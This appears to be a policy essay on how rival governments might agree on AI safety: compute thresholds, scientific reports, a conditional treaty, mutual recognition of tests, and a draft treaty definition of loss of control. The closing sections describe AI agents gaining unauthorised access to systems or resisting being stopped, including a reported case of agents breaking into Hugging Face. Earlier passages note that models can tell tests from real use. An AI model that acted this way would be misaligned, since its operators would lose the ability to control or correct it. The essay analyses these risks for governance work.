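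The last part is a rule for updating the threshold. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After two years a developer needs an eighth as much, so an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁵. A model with that ability would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review is for governments to meet every year in Geneva to revise the number, and another is to revise it every couple of months.

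Each authority updates its own rules. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, a California agency advises the state legislature every year, and China's TC260 has revised its framework every September. A treaty could borrow a voting rule from the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If its members fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. The governments that insisted on consensus in the weapons talks would probably resist such a rule for AI.

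### Two scientific reports and a research agenda

Scientists might seem a neutral source for the list of harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- malicious use, which includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions, which include unreliable answers and loss of control
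- systemic risks, which are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The writers later dropped them to focus on frontier risks, partly because they expected the UN panel to cover the broader ones.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI organises its July 2026 report by area of life and policy instead of by cause. Its seven domains include the economy, security, human rights, and culture and child safety. The panel lists bias alongside deception and loss of control as cases where a system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. A recruitment tool rejecting older applicants is therefore the same kind of failure as an agent escaping its operators' control. Bias is outside the scope of the other report.

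The two reports agree about the main frontier dangers. Both discuss cyberattacks, biological misuse, manipulation and loss of control, and warn that models can distinguish tests from real use. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Both treat the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. The UN panel says the extent of the risk is still poorly understood.

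This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to Bengio's report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. The panel's membership is more persuasive, because it includes two experts from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, and its report represents a broad consensus among its members.

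Treaty drafters who borrow terms from these reports should be careful with "systemic risk". In EU law it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with weapons or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues put those dangers in their other two categories and use "systemic" for effects on jobs and autonomy. Scholefield and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean harm to the labour market, the environment and global equality, and exclude them from their proposed treaty. A European lawyer might think this exclusion covered the main dangers the treaty is meant to address.

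Neither scientific report binds a government. The General Assembly told its panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the members serve in a personal capacity. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory". Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations either, and their report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. More than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers for it. The published list includes China but not the United States, which took part in the 2024 interim edition.

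Governments approve the summary of each major report by the UN's climate panel line by line, a step that both AI reports lack. This makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings later, but it still took separate treaties to oblige any country to cut emissions. The next annual report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for the second global dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

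The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, deals with remedies more than risks. It came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and Chinese universities. They divided technical safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. Risk assessment matters most for a shared baseline because it includes work on measurements precise and repeatable enough for different auditors to use.

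The participants also argued that competitors can benefit from sharing some safety research, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. They agreed on which problems deserve study, which is easier than agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. An American and a Chinese researcher can both want a better test for deception but disagree about whether a model that fails it should be sold.

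### One definition for everyone

Governments could try to write all this into one common definition of AI safety. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet conference, has proposed a version of this. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on the proposal. Most contributors were Chinese, including staff of Alibaba, Tencent and the think tank CAICT, but some came from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The contributors want widely accepted frameworks and standards as early as possible, in a system centred on the UN. They argue that national rules cannot contain AI's risks because those risks cross borders, and that countries at different stages of development will cooperate only if the system also addresses their priorities.

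The main objection is that a definition that satisfies everyone has to be either very vague or very long. This proposal, for example, lengthens the definition by counting vulnerable supply chains and problems with cross-border flows of technology among AI's risks. It also criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset. To accept that account, the United States would have to agree that its own chip policy makes AI less safe.

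A framework convention might limit the dilution. Governments would first agree on a broad aim and later negotiate protocols with precise duties, as they did for climate change. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, recommend this for AI. To stop the convention from becoming too broad, they suggest listing the protocols at the start and setting timelines for negotiating them. The climate precedent is only mildly encouraging, because governments adopted the convention in 1992 but the first protocol with binding cuts only in 1997, and the United States never ratified that protocol.

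### A treaty on a few dangers

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, would rather have a narrow treaty with strong duties. Their "conditional AI safety treaty" covers malicious use and malfunctions, including loss of control, and would work roughly as follows:

1. AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as the technology changes.
2. During the training of any model above the threshold, public testers examine it at agreed intervals, with access to some or all of its inner workings.
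3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government concerned must make sure that development pauses.
4. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
5. Cloud companies report how much compute their customers use, and governments monitor the chip trade and inspect data centres.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as members.

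The proposal is much more precise about procedure than any summit text. But it does not define an "unacceptable" risk, so the institutes would have to answer the question that ministers left open in Seoul. It also requires powers and staff that the institutes do not yet have. The British and American institutes test models with the companies' consent and cannot order a pause, and China's counterpart has no large testing staff.

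Critics of a narrow treaty can also object that it would cover some problems with bias, as a kind of malfunction, but not job losses, environmental damage or inequality. Scholefield and colleagues consider these harms important but leave them out because the measures they reviewed do not directly apply to them. That is reasonable, since a compute threshold would not help a clerk who loses a job to software. Still, a government whose citizens mostly face these other harms would have little reason to sign. The treaty's supporters suggest offering such countries a share of the technology or better access to trade, which would bring some of the omitted subjects back into the negotiations.

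Rivals also worry about what they might give away by cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in four areas of technical work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged verification methods and written protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

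Verification can be limited to checking a claim that both sides already know about, such as the amount of compute used in a training run. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 applied this principle by letting its members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Evaluations reveal more, because testers use special techniques to draw out a model's full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. A test of whether AI could attack a power grid might also require details of the grid.

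Governments have mostly done the reverse. The international network of institutes has concentrated on joint evaluations, which are easier because China is not a member. For the United States and China, Bucknall and colleagues' findings suggest starting with written protocols on thresholds and incidents, then developing ways to verify compliance. One weakness of protocols is that governments and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own interests. The paper assesses only the risks of cooperation in each area, so a subject that is safe to cooperate on may not be very useful.

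### Recognition without a common definition

Under mutual recognition, governments would keep their own definitions and accept some of each other's tests or approvals. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) describes legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmented rules and identical ones. The study, written for the United Nations University and funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, compares Britain, China, South Korea and Singapore on self-driving cars, education and cross-border data. In these areas, regulators deal with specific products and practices and do not have to settle what AI safety means in general.

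Chin and colleagues begin with a broad definition of AI safety that draws on the British government's 2023 definition. But they warn that shared terms are not enough, because "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted meaning. Among other things, they suggest that developers disclose how a system works so that each institution can compare the facts with its own principles.

Scholefield and colleagues explain that an institute may be able to get deep access only to models from its own country. Even the narrow treaty would therefore require other institutes to recognize its results.

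If one country's approval is valid everywhere, countries may end up competing to have the most lenient tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing one country's tests, a 20% chance in another and a 60% chance in a third. A developer that needs all three approvals has at most a 10% chance of selling the model in all three countries. If it needs only one, it will apply to the most lenient country and have a 60% chance. That country may also gain fees and investment, so the others have a reason to relax their own tests.

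Europe has had this problem with medical devices, which a maker can sell across the EU after approval by any one of many certification bodies. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerously flawed hip implant and found a body that was prepared to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of these bodies. A common minimum test for AI would reduce the danger, but governments would need to agree on the harms and thresholds they had hoped to avoid discussing.

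An agreement limited to a few dangers therefore looks like the best starting point for rival governments. Governments that already trust each other's testers could also agree to recognize each other's test results for those dangers. A common definition of all AI safety would take the longest to reach and would add the least, because each government could sign it without changing its existing rules.

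### A draft definition of loss of control

Loss of control is a hard case for a narrow agreement because the EU and China both name it and the Trump administration's order of June 2026 does not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The definition comes from the panel's study of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it.

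This definition suits a scientific report, but it would cause trouble in an agreement. The panel's own July report says that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. A strict reader could therefore conclude that every agent in use is already out of control. A duty to send an alert needs an event with a beginning. A possible clause would be:

> Loss of control occurs when a general-purpose AI system gains access to computers, money or equipment that its operators have not authorised it to use, or resists their attempt to stop it, and in either case they fail to regain control within one hour. This applies whether or not the event causes harm, but does not cover an operator's deliberate use of a system to attack others.

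The clause refers to operators because developers can't recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. If the developer had to be able to stop every copy, all such models would count as out of control from release. China, whose companies publish many of the leading ones, would not agree to that.

A test agent that spends three hours inside another company's network would count, even if nobody noticed until the next morning. A model that attacks a hospital at a criminal's direction would not, because the criminal controls it. A separate clause on cyberattacks should cover that case. The one-hour limit is arbitrary. Ten minutes would suit fast agents better, while a full day would mean far fewer reports for companies to file.

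| Government | Reason to accept | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Its code already makes companies examine loss of control | Its reporting duties mostly require serious harm or a serious breach, and its AI Act exempts military systems |
| United States | The clause describes a security breach and does not mention political content | Its June order does not name the danger, and it fears a step towards global regulation |
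| China | Its 2026 framework describes models that take permissions without authorisation or refuse instructions | *Shikong*, its term for loss of control, also covers warehouse robots and other single-purpose machines |

The EU, China and the United States could probably all accept this wording for a voluntary alert channel, judging by their own documents. The EU would want to limit it to civilian systems. The Chinese version should describe the event in full rather than rely on *shikong*. The United States would call the technology "Super Intelligence", which would do no harm if the text made clear that the term meant AI. The clause also fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of alerts about serious incidents involving each country's models.

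The answers would change if the same clause triggered a duty to pause development, as in the conditional treaty. The Trump administration would almost certainly refuse, given its stated opposition to global governance of AI. China might well refuse too if foreign testers had to confirm that the danger was over. Even a duty to report would raise the problem of evidence again. Somebody has to establish when the hour began, and usually only the company that ran the system would have the records.
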